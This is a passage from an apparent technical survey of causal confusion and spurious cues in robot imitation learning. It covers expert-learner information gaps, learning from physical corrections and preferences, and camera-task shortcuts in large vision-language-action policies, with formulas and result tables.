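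For these problems they propose ALICE, a family of methods that combine the existing demonstrations with a simulator. One version runs the policy in the simulator and gives each demonstrated state s the weight

ρ_policy(s) / ρ_expert(s)

where ρ is how often the policy or the expert visits that state. A driver starts to brake for a pedestrian, with the light still off, in 1 of 600 images. If the policy finds itself in that situation in 12 of 600, the image counts twelve times as much in the next round of training. No one has to identify the light as the culprit. Spencer and colleagues prove that the errors then grow only in proportion to the length of the task, provided the weights are accurate. They could not show a practical benefit on the standard tasks, because cloning already did so well there.

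More demonstrations and better weights would not help if the driver responds to something the camera doesn't record. If she brakes because she hears a siren, for example, the brake light is the only sign in the image that she has just heard a reason to brake. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the brake light this way, with the actual hazard as a hidden confounder behind both the braking and the light. Spencer and colleagues agree that in such a case the policy would do badly even with unlimited data.

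## Learners that see less than the expert did

Demonstrators often have information that the policies learning from them lack. A driver brakes for a siren that the camera doesn't record, someone guiding a robot through a search remembers which drawers she has opened, and an expert program in a simulator can look up the position of every car. An engineer can try to supply the missing information by giving the policy more inputs, such as earlier images or another sensor. But each new input also brings correlations that hold in the recordings and may fail once the policy is in control.

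### The stopped car that stays stopped

A single camera image doesn't show how fast the car is moving. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) therefore also gave their policy the car's current speed, and trained it by behavioural cloning in the driving simulator CARLA. In the recordings, a car stopped at a red light is almost always still stopped a moment later. The policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it often failed to start again after a stop. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. The engineer can't solve it by hiding the speed, as she could with the brake light, because the policy needs the speed to decide when to accelerate or brake.

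Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the policies trained on more data got stuck in a larger share of test drives. If a car waits at a light for 30 seconds and its camera takes ten images a second, about 300 images pair low speed with staying still for every one that shows the car setting off. More hours of similar driving don't change that ratio.

To counter this, the researchers had the network also predict the car's speed from the image alone. This encourages it to pick up visual signs such as traffic lights and free road, which the policy can use instead of the speed reading. Some cars still got stuck, but in an unfamiliar town and weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic, it rose only from 54% to 56%.

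*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) attributes the difficulty to data coverage. Each added variable spreads the training data over more combinations of inputs, so the policy is more likely to meet one it has hardly seen.

### Removing what only the previous action explains

Past images add far more inputs than a speed reading does. Two successive images show how other cars are moving, but they also reveal what the driver just did. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a driver who brakes at a red light and accelerates when it turns green. A policy that repeats her previous action makes only one mistake on the recording, but on the road it would never set off, much like the policy that followed the brake light. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem.

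They looked for it in six simulated robots whose policies received only the joint positions from two successive moments. On every robot, the cloned policy's next action was easier to predict from its previous nine actions than the expert's was. One two-legged walker kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it, and fell over.

Removing all information about the previous action would go too far. Successive actions are so similar that this would also remove much of what predicts the next one. Wen and colleagues remove only the information that the two actions don't share. An encoder E condenses the observations into a list of numbers e, and a decoder F turns e into an action. A third network, the adversary D, tries to work out the expert's previous action a_{t−1} from e, but it also receives her correct next action a_t. Training adjusts E and F to make the following sum small, and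 D to make it large:

L(F(e), a_t) + λ KL(e) − α L(D(e, a_t), a_{t−1})

L is the prediction error, and λ and α set the weight of each term. While the driver keeps braking, the adversary can infer the previous action from the next one, so leaving the previous action out of e does not lower the sum. When she sets off, the next action is to accelerate, and the adversary can only learn from e that she was braking just before, so leaving this out lowers the sum. The KL term penalizes all the information the encoder passes on, which discourages other irrelevant details.

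The table shows the average reward per episode.

| Robot | Cloning, one observation | Cloning, two observations | Method of Wen and colleagues | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |

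The second observation usually helped even ordinary cloning, and the new method made better use of it. On Hopper, using the adversary without the KL term made the error on held-out demonstrations about ten times larger but more than doubled the reward. The improvement was not significant with image inputs, which limits what the results imply for cars and robots with cameras.

### A few frames instead of the whole history

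The adversary works against a false cue that the engineer can name in advance, but long histories contain other false cues. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms on tasks that require memory, such as putting two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then pressing a button. A policy that received evenly spaced past images sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or tried to grasp again after a successful grasp. It was replaying the usual sequence of a demonstration, not repeating the last action.

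Sobol Mark and colleagues blame thin coverage of the possible histories, since skilled demonstrators show very few of them. If a task can go in just two noticeably different ways each second, there are about a thousand possible histories after ten seconds and about a million after twenty.

To test whether a better training signal could make up for this, they used a simulated task in which a robot enters a seven-digit password. They trained the image network to predict how many buttons the robot had pressed so far, which is what the policy has to remember. The network's predictions became more accurate on new demonstrations, but their accuracy fell from 86% to 18% on the policy's own attempts, and the policy's success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

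Big Picture Policies (BPP) gives the policy the current images and a few past frames that mark important events. For each task, a person writes a short criterion, such as "a drawer is open and its inside is visible". Once a second, an off-the-shelf vision-language model compares the latest wrist-camera image with the previous one and judges whether the event has happened. The program keeps only the first frame of each event. If a robot picking up marshmallows misses three times before it gets a handful, its selected frames still resemble those from a demonstration without a miss. Because the model takes three to five seconds to answer, the program withholds each selected frame for three seconds during training.

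The table gives success rates on the real robot. "Past-action prediction" is the best earlier method. It gives the policy the full history and trains it to predict its past actions.

| Task | Selected frames | Past-action prediction | Full history | Current images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key in one of six drawers | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| Add two handfuls of marshmallows | 65.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
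| Swap a mug in a coffee machine | 60.0% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 56.0% | 52.0% | 21.0% | 6.5% |
| Average | 53.6% | 31.8% | 12.8% | 14.4% |

The paper reports a 70% gain over the best earlier method, which is a relative figure. The absolute gain is about 22 percentage points, and only 4 on the puzzle.

Past-action prediction makes the policy retain information about past actions, which is nearly the opposite of what Wen and colleagues recommend. It helps when those actions show how far the task has progressed, as in the puzzle. It doesn't help in the drawer search, where the arm pulls back the same way whether it found the drawer empty or failed to grasp the key.

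On the mug task, the first additional demonstrations made the full-history policy worse, but with enough of them it caught up with BPP. Codevilla and colleagues saw no such recovery from inertia, possibly because a single program drove all their cars, while several people with different strategies recorded the robot demonstrations.

BPP's failures mostly involved situations missing from the demonstrations, such as dropping the key inside a drawer. Occasionally the vision-language model misclassified an empty-handed drop as a successful one, so the robot pressed the button too early. The method also relies on a person to decide which events matter in each task.

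### A compass that the wind disturbs

Memory may not be enough if the expert has an instrument that the learner lacks. The engineer may add a stand-in sensor, but that can have faults too. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, simulated this with a four-legged "ant" robot in a windy maze. The expert knows which way the ant is facing. The learner instead has a compass that the wind disturbs. Neither the expert nor the learner can observe the wind, which also pushes the ant around. In the recordings, the compass readings help predict where the expert will turn. If the wind pattern changes, a policy that relies on the compass steers the ant into walls.

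Tagor and colleagues work through a smaller case with exact probabilities. A traveller can take an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, or a sheltered one, which succeeds 75% of the time in any weather. The wind blows a quarter of the time during the demonstrations, so both routes are equally good. The expert takes whichever route she is facing, which is the sheltered one two thirds of the time. The learner's compass points to the route she is facing in calm weather, and to the other one when the wind blows.

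When the compass points to the sheltered route, the expert takes that route in 6 of 7 cases. When it points to the exposed route, she takes that one in 3 of 5. Following the compass is therefore the best way to predict her choice, but it is a poor way to travel:

| Policy | Success with wind 25% of the time | Success with wind 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75% | 58% |
| Follow the compass | 69% | 40% |
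| Ignore the compass, take the sheltered route two thirds of the time | 75% | 58% |
| Ignore the compass, always take the sheltered route | 75% | 75% |

The compass does the most harm in windy weather, when following it puts the traveller on the exposed route two thirds of the time. Neither unlimited demonstrations nor giving some recordings more weight, as ALICE does, would change these figures. Tagor and colleagues prove that any method that only changes how much each observation counts will still follow the compass, because following it gives the best prediction for every reading.

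### How a diagram rules out the compass

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. In the ant's diagram, the heading influences the expert's action and the compass, while the wind influences the compass and the chance of success. No arrow leads out of the compass. The compass is a collider, which is a variable with arrows coming in from two others.

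Suppose the heading and the wind are unrelated. They become related once we know the compass reading, because if the compass points east while the ant faces north, the wind must be blowing. A learner that uses the compass therefore opens a path between the expert's action and success that has nothing to do with the action's effects:

action ← heading → compass ← wind → success

Tagor and colleagues choose the inputs with a rule called the sequential π-backdoor criterion, which Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim published in 2021. For each action X_t that can affect the outcome Y, one deletes the arrows leading out of X_t, which leaves only its non-causal links to Y. Later actions follow the learner's policy. A set of inputs Z_t is acceptable if, in this altered diagram,

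X_t ⊥ Y | Z_t

This means that once we know Z_t, the action gives no further information about the outcome. The rule keeps the ant's position, joint angles and velocities and excludes the compass.

If the diagram is correct and acceptable inputs exist, a policy that copies the expert's action probabilities given those inputs can match her performance. The third row of the table is an example. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that the ant's hidden heading keeps it from fully meeting the condition, so the learner can only approximate the expert.

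Applying the rule to a whole episode is slow, taking 4.1 hours for 2,000 steps, and the list of inputs grows with every step. Tagor and colleagues instead analyse a short window of k steps, which takes seconds, and reuse the result throughout the episode. They prove that the reused inputs satisfy the criterion if the causal structure is the same at every step and no influence, including one through hidden variables, reaches back more than k steps. They used a ten-step window for the ant.

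### Results with and without the compass

Small errors can still accumulate in a long maze when the policy has good inputs. Tagor and colleagues therefore combined the rule with two methods that let the policy practise in the simulator. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for each step in the expert's recordings and 0 for each of the policy's own steps, while IQ-Learn infers a reward from the expert's behaviour. They compared these with cloning and GAIL. They also tested a humanoid robot that uses a vibration sensor as a proxy for its velocity, although earth tremors disturb the sensor. Each cell gives the success rate without the misleading sensor, then with it.

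| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | SQIL | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6% | 77.9% / 0% | 74.1% / 0% | 90.7% / 0% | 84.3% / 0% |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9% | 39.8% / 0% | 7.3% / 0% | 45.0% / 0% | 58.9% / 0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 10.4% / 5.4% | 0% / 0% | 24.7% / 0.1% | 19.1% / 2.4% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 8.0% / 5.0% | 0% / 0% | 8.0% / 0% | 3.0% / 0% |

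GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn performed about equally well with and without the extra sensor under the training disturbances. The fault appeared only when the disturbances changed.

The zeros also depend on how strongly the wind disturbed the compass. At 15% of full strength, GAIL solved the medium maze slightly more often with the compass (80.5%) than without it (76.6%), because a mostly accurate compass is useful. At 50%, SQIL and IQ-Learn failed every time with the compass. In the large maze, even at 15%, the best learner with a compass succeeded only 21.2% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the best learner without one.

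### Who draws the diagram?

Tagor and colleagues designed the simulated mazes, so they knew the diagram. For a real robot, someone would have to draw it from knowledge of the task or estimate it from data, and a missing arrow could lead them to choose the wrong inputs.

Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to find the relevant causes from data. They condensed images of the surrounding traffic in CARLA into 128 numbers and kept those whose past values helped predict the expert's speed. Only two remained, both related to the car in front. The resulting policy got stuck in 6% of drives, compared with 40% and 42% for two earlier methods. But a version that used all 128 numbers got stuck in 4%, and its overall failure rate was almost the same (22% versus 20%), so picking out the causes contributed little to the improvement. The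 selection test also relies on the data including everything that influences the expert's speed, which is not the case for a learner that sees less than the expert.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* does without a full diagram by using the order of events. In its example, a program learns to set airline fares from past prices. The airline's experts know about seasons and events that the data omit, so the program needs the price history to infer them. But prices also reflect fluctuating operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set their profit margin. If cost fluctuations at least k steps apart are unrelated, history from before that point can help to infer the season without revealing today's fluctuation. The method looks for a policy π that satisfies

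E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

Here a_t is the recorded price, h_t is the history up to now and h_{t−k} is the history up to k steps ago. The equation requires the policy's errors to average to zero for any given older history. The program first learns to predict the recent history and the price from the older history, then trains the policy on these predictions. This works only if the cost fluctuations are added to the price and the engineer knows roughly how long they last. The longer they last, the larger k must be, and the less information the older history contains about the present.

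## People who show a robot arm what mattered

Drawing a causal diagram of a kitchen is hard, but a person standing next to a robot arm can usually see its mistake and push it. Suppose the arm is carrying a cup of coffee too high above the table. Its owner pushes it down and accidentally moves it closer to her laptop. Her push is corrective feedback about the arm's height, but the movement toward the laptop is incidental.

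Most robots treat a person's push as a disturbance. The arm gives way and then returns to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the push as evidence about what the person wants. In its first user study, ten people corrected an arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They spent less time and effort when the arm learned from their pushes. But the arm had only one adjustable preference in each task, so a push could not teach it anything about a second one.

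### From a push to new weights

The robot scores a path ξ by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight:

R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

Φ(ξ) is a list of numbers that describe the path, such as how close the cup stays to the table. The designer chooses these features, and the robot learns the weights θ. When somebody pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path ξ_r smoothly in the direction of the push and treats the result, ξ_h, as the path the person would have preferred. It then updates the weights:

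θ_new = θ_old + α [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

A feature's weight goes up if the feature is higher on the corrected path and down if it is lower. This rule comes from finding the most probable weights. Losey and colleagues assume that people are more likely to make a correction the more it improves the path, which adds θ · [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)] to the log-probability of θ. They also assume that the right weights are probably close to the current ones, which subtracts ‖θ − θ_old‖²/2α. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the rule.

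The table works through the owner's push with α = 1.

| | Closeness to table | Distance from laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Path after the push | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Difference | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Weight before the push | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weight after updating both features | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Weight after updating only the most changed feature | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If the robot updates both weights, it learns to keep the cup low but also, mistakenly, to give the laptop less weight. It then replans the rest of the path with these weights, so one push near the first table also lowers the cup over a second table. The mistake about the laptop affects the rest of the path too.

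### One feature at a time

In 2018, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed the rule in the last row of the table. The robot assumes that the person means to change only one feature at a time, and updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the full version of the method, the robot would calculate how changing each weight would alter its best path, and pick the weight whose effect most resembles the push. That is too slow to do while somebody is pushing, so the simpler rule has the robot assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature.

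Losey and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated robot with a simulated person who wanted the cup closer to the table. When the person corrected the robot perfectly, the rules worked equally well. When the person made random errors and tended to pull the cup towards their own body, the robot that updated everything needed corrections in an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for the robot that updated one feature. The first robot had learned from the early pulls to stay close to the person, who then had to undo this.

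In the user study by Bajcsy and colleagues, people also taught the robot better with the one-feature rule, especially when the task required changing several features. People can still correct several features under this rule because they can correct a different one at each moment.

The rule fails when the person's accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the owner lowers the cup by 0.1 but accidentally moves it 0.2 towards the laptop, the robot changes only the laptop weight and learns nothing about height. The features also need a common scale, or the robot will keep choosing whichever has the largest numbers.

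Both rules treat a push as evidence that something is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* that earlier work assumes people correct a robot only when its goal differs significantly from theirs and can accurately predict whether a correction is necessary. A nervous owner who pushes the arm away from a laptop it was going to avoid anyway would change the robot's weights as much as an owner with good reason to push.

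### When no known feature fits

The robot can also learn the wrong lesson when its list of features is incomplete. Suppose the arm holds the cup at an angle and the owner twists the arm to bring the cup upright, but the robot tracks only height. Twisting the arm usually raises or lowers the cup a little, so the robot concludes that she cares about height. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) describes the same problem in a robot that has no feature for distance to objects. When a person pushes its arm away from a laptop, the robot attributes the push to some other feature.

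Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a way for the robot to notice this. It compares the actual push u with the weakest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A person who wants to lower the cup will push more or less straight down, so u and u* will be similar. A person who twists the cup uses much more force than the small change in height requires. The robot's confidence that it understands the push is

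β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ reflects how much people dislike effort. Suppose the push has a strength of 5. If the weakest equivalent push has a strength of 4.9, the difference between the squares is 0.99. If it has a strength of 1, the difference is 24, so the robot's confidence is about 24 times lower.

To find out which values of β indicate a missing feature, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a particular property of the arm's motion, and calculated β with and without that property on the robot's list. Confidence was significantly higher when the list included it. The robot can therefore estimate the probability w that one of its features explains a push, and reduce the update accordingly:

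θ_new = θ_old + α w [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

Another 12 people then corrected the arm when it carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating its confidence led to significantly better paths than trusting every push. In the other half, where it had the feature, the two methods did equally well.

Participants noticed less unwanted learning with the new method, but did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because a robot that discounts a push about the cup's angle still holds the cup at the wrong angle. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could stop and ask when its confidence is low for every possible set of weights.

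The robot won't ask if a feature it already knows happens to fit the demonstration. Bobu and colleagues also had people guide the arm through whole demonstrations while keeping the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. From one starting position, some of the paths also stayed away from the laptop. After one of these demonstrations, the robot was highly confident that the laptop was what mattered. As with the red cup on the left, the demonstration fit two rules, but here the robot could not consider the correct one. Other demonstrations passed close to the laptop, and the robot's confidence was lower when it considered all 12 together.

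A longer list of features would not necessarily help, because a robot with more features is more likely to have one that fits a given push by accident. Bobu and colleagues conclude that robots with richer models need more varied input to detect that something is missing.

### Markers and spoken descriptions

A policy that learns from camera images has no list of features to check, but the person can tell it what matters while giving the demonstration. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), people stick small printed markers on the relevant objects and describe what they are doing, for example "pick up the cup". A camera tracks each marker's position during the demonstration.

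An image-and-text model finds the objects the person mentions and draws a box around each one. The program also draws boxes around the marked objects, then blacks out everything outside the boxes. If a bowl always stands next to the cup but nobody marks or mentions it, the bowl is blacked out, except for any part inside a box. The program paints over the markers so that the robot won't need to see them later.

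Training has two phases. In the first, a network f turns each masked image into a short list of numbers, which the policy uses to predict the person's action. Part of the list must match the recorded marker positions. The rest can encode anything else in the boxes that helps predict the action, such as whether a light on the coffee machine is on. The training loss is the sum of the errors in the actions and in the marker positions.

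The robot will have no markers or descriptions when it works alone. In the second phase, another network c therefore learns to produce the same numbers from the complete image. Training minimises

Σ ‖f(x, y′) − c(x, y)‖²

where x is the position of the arm, y is the complete image and y′ is the masked one.

The second phase could reintroduce reliance on the bowl. If the bowl stands next to the cup in every complete image, c can reduce its error by locating the cup from the bowl. Dai and colleagues expect c to focus on the objects in the boxes, but the loss doesn't require it to. They also recommend "play data", extra images of other arrangements with markers and descriptions but no demonstrated actions. These take less work to collect than full demonstrations, and they break the correlation if they show the cup without the bowl beside it.

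### Results with and without markers

In a simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block that had always been on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL also picked the block up from the centre almost every time, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. Some of this advantage may come from the play data, which showed the block in random positions. Dai and colleagues mention only one other method that used these images. On a task that depended on whether a light was on, ordinary behavioural cloning also did well.

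They next tested a real arm on four tasks, using 10 demonstrations for the button task and 20 for each of the others. In training, the relevant object always appeared with something irrelevant.

| Task | What matters | What accompanied it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Stir vegetables or scoop meat | The contents of the pan | A tomato can with the vegetables, a sauce bottle with the meat |
| Press a button | The red button | A yellow cup behind it |
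| Pick up a cup | The cup | A bowl in front of it |
| Pull a bowl to the centre | The bowl | An eggplant inside it and a carrot in front |

The tests broke these pairings, so they were crossed tests. CIVIL succeeded significantly more often on every task than a method that adjusts its visual features to the spoken instructions. It also beat a method that receives both the full image and a cut-out of the relevant object. That method succeeded less than 15% of the time, but it had to find the object again while the robot was working, and it often failed to do so once the gripper touched the object. The comparison therefore doesn't show that picking out the relevant object is useless without markers.

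Markers take time to place, so Dai and colleagues also compared CIVIL with behavioural cloning with teaching time held fixed. Ten students taught the arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, they gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about 9 with markers and speech. The researchers then trained each policy on seven minutes of pooled data. CIVIL brought the cup to the machine in over 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for behavioural cloning.

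Much of this gap arose before the robot had to find the machine. Behavioural cloning failed to pick up the cup in 48% of tests and CIVIL in 15%, although the cup always started in the same place. The markers may therefore have helped mainly by making the grasp more precise, and only partly by preventing confusion about which objects mattered. Eight of the ten students had worked with robots before, so people without that experience might find it harder to decide what to mark.

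### If the teacher forgets an object

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget an important object or mention an irrelevant one, but they did not test the effects of these mistakes, which should differ. If the teacher mentions the bowl unnecessarily, the bowl stays in the masked images and the policy may use it as a shortcut, as it could without masking.

If she forgets the coffee machine's indicator light, and it lies outside every box, the program blacks it out. The policy then can't learn to respond to the light, and in the second phase c learns to reproduce numbers that don't reflect the light. Further demonstrations with the same omission would not help. With ordinary cloning, the policy would at least have had a chance to learn that the light matters. Dai and colleagues suggest that the robot could remind people of objects during the demonstration.

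### Guessing what the teacher meant

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, don't ask the teacher for anything beyond the demonstrations. They assume that her actions are imperfect versions of a simpler policy that she has in mind. For each recorded action a, their method, Counter-BC, considers all actions within a distance Δ as things she might have meant. The policy π can choose any of them, and training makes the following sum small:

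−Σ π̂(a′ | s) log π(a′ | s)

Here s is the situation, a′ ranges over the possible intended actions, and π̂ is the policy's probability for each action, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The sum is smallest when the policy confidently picks one action near the recorded one.

Suppose a person moves a joystick at speeds of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 in three almost identical situations. With Δ = 0.4, she might have meant anything from 0.1 to 0.9 the first time, 0.5 to 1.3 the second and 0 to 0.8 the third. Any constant speed between 0.5 and 0.8 fits all three, so the policy doesn't have to reproduce her unsteadiness. The method is the same as behavioural cloning when Δ is 0, but if Δ is very large, the demonstrations no longer constrain the policy.

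Sagheb and Losey had 20 people use a joystick to teach a robot arm to play air hockey, and recorded two minutes of play from each person. The robot hit the puck significantly more often with Counter-BC than with ordinary cloning or two other methods designed for imperfect teachers. In simulations, Counter-BC beat cloning by an average of 10% at guiding a car through an intersection and 39% at balancing a pole. But Counter-BC did worse than cloning when Δ was too large.

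Counter-BC helps with errors in the teacher's movements but not with misleading objects. If she always reaches accurately for a cup that has a bowl next to it, "reach for the cup" and "reach beside the bowl" are both simple policies that fit her actions. The method may also preserve habitual errors. The artificial errors in the simulations were equally likely in every direction, but someone who always pulls the arm slightly towards her body gives consistent demonstrations, which contain no inconsistency for Counter-BC to correct. It also tends to reduce deliberate variety, such as passing an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, to a single choice.

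### Comparing two paths

A person can also watch the robot follow two paths and say which she prefers, without touching the arm. In the usual model of such comparisons, the probability that she prefers path A to path B is

1 / (1 + e^(−θ · [Φ(A) − Φ(B)]))

The expression contains the same feature difference as the update rule for pushes, so it has the same ambiguity. Suppose path A scores 0.4 higher than path B on closeness to the table and 0.2 higher on distance from the laptop. Somebody who cares only about the table, with a weight of 5, would choose A 88% of the time, and so would somebody who cares only about the laptop, with a weight of 10. Asking about more pairs in which the features differ in the same proportion would not tell these two people apart.

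In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien and colleagues found that a learned reward can predict new comparisons almost perfectly and still depend on incidental features. When they trained a policy to maximise such a reward, the policy moved into situations unlike those in the comparisons, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low. Irrelevant features, errors in the stated preferences and missing information about the situation could all make this worse.

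*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) combines comparisons with demonstrations and pushes, and doesn't need a list of features. It trains several neural networks to give the person's own path a higher reward than slightly altered versions of it. This is almost the opposite of Counter-BC, which treats nearby actions as ones the person may have intended. If the person accidentally moves the cup towards the laptop, the networks learn to give that path a higher reward than similar ones that stay further away.

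Comparisons can correct such a mistake if the robot chooses the right pair of paths. Mehta and Losey have it pick the paths whose ranking would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward, much as the expert queries in the driving example targeted situations where the candidate policies differed. If some networks reward closeness to the laptop and others don't, a useful pair of paths would differ mainly in their distance from it. But if all the networks have learned the same shortcut, the robot will have little uncertainty about it, and so no reason to choose a pair that tests it.

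## Robots that follow the camera angle instead of the instruction

The largest robot policies learn from more than a million demonstrations, which many laboratories recorded independently. Xing and colleagues found that even this much variety often fails to break accidental links like the one between the red cup and the left side of the table. In a simulator, they told three such policies to put a spoon on a towel, and all three went to pick up a can of Coke. The training data included both tasks, but in recordings from different laboratories. The policies apparently acted on how the scene looked and ignored the instruction.

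Xing and colleagues then produced the same fault on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0, a pretrained vision-language-action model, on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed from the left, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, all filmed from the right. Both bags were always on the table. When they asked for the snack bag but gave the robot the left camera's view, the robot tended to go for the tissue bag.

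### A million demonstrations in separate piles

The policies in the simulator had learned from Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of robot demonstrations. Xing and colleagues examined a widely used selection of 27 datasets from it. Within a dataset, the scenes and camera positions hardly vary, and most datasets contain fewer than ten tasks. The robot, room, camera and tasks tend to change together from one dataset to the next. Of the 182,158 tasks in the selection, only 165 appear in more than one dataset. A policy that recognises the room can therefore rule out nearly all of the tasks without using the instruction.

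Such correlations also arise within single datasets. In one Berkeley dataset, people moved behind the robot during recording, and the background happened to change at about the same times as the task. In another dataset, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so a policy could not learn from the lighting what to do.

### How much the camera reveals about the task

Let u be the task and v the camera angle. Suppose that two datasets of equal size share no tasks and no angles, and that within each dataset the angle is unrelated to the task. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely tasks have an entropy of 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which one it is. In the combined data, one can first ask which dataset a task belongs to, which takes 1 bit, and then identify it within that dataset:

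H(u) = 1 + [H(u₁) + H(u₂)] / 2

The same holds for H(v). The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits that the angle reveals about the task. Here the angle always reveals the dataset and nothing more, so I(u, v) = 1. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average of the two entropies, so that 0 means the task and the angle are unrelated and 1 means that each determines the other:

2 I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)] = 4 / (C + 4)

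C is the sum of the four entropies within the datasets, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂). In the experiment with the two bags, each dataset had one task and one angle, so C is 0 and the result is 1. If each dataset instead has four equally likely object positions and four equally likely angles, C is 8 and the result is 1/3. The angle still reveals 1 bit about the task because it identifies the dataset, but identifying the task now takes 3 bits. A policy that uses only the angle can't tell which of four positions to reach for, so it needs other information too.

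Overlap between the datasets reduces how much the camera reveals about the task. Suppose the engineer adds demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras, until they make up half of each dataset. The camera then reveals half a bit about the task on average, down from one bit, and the normalised figure falls from 1 to 0.4. The left camera's dataset also now contains two different tasks, so the policy needs the instruction to choose between them.

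For overlapping datasets in general, Xing and colleagues give an upper limit of 1 − C/(C + 4 − K), where K rises from 0 for no overlap to 4 when the datasets contain all the same tasks and angles. However, their proof holds only if the shared tasks and angles are equally common in both datasets. Suppose both datasets contain the same two tasks and two cameras, but each uses its own main task and its own main camera 99% of the time. K is then 4 and the limit is zero, yet the camera matches the task in 98% of the recordings and the true figure is 0.86. Adding a handful of crossed recordings to each dataset therefore helps much less than the formula implies.

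A related calculation in *APT* (2026) explains why ordinary training does little to discourage the shortcut. If the image leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the instruction, the best policy that ignores the instruction has a training loss at most ε higher than the best policy that uses it. When two instructions are equally common and the camera angle identifies the right one 99% of the time, ε is only 0.08 bits. The policy that ignores the instruction is also simpler, and *APT* argues that this biases training towards it.

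### Breaking the link between camera and task

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm moves a bowl from one of ten starting positions to a plate. They paired one group of positions with one range of camera angles and another group with a second range, then swapped the ranges for a crossed test. They tested π0, the smaller MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy. Widening the two ranges or bringing them closer together weakened the shortcut in all three models, and their success on the crossed test rose from zero. The shortcut faded before the policies could do the task. More starting positions also helped π0 and MiniVLA, but not Diffusion Policy, which receives no instructions.

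More varied camera angles can also make the problem worse. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of angles from two to ten by giving each task its own, MiniVLA's success on the crossed test fell to zero. Each angle now identified a single task rather than a group of tasks.

On the real robot arm, the researchers added a third object filmed by both cameras. They also tried augmentation, altering existing recordings to create new ones. An image-generating model redrew each picture from the other camera's viewpoint. People watched the test videos and scored each attempt 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for an attempt to follow the instruction.

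| Training data for π0 | Average shortcut score | Success on the crossed test |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object under both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

Both changes helped a good deal. Ten trials per condition are too few to tell which is better, but the generated views require no new recordings. In another experiment, a program cut objects out of the images and pasted them into each other's scenes. A banana that had appeared only on a yellow tablecloth now also appeared on a bare table, and the shortcut score on the real arm fell from 0.8 to 0.25.

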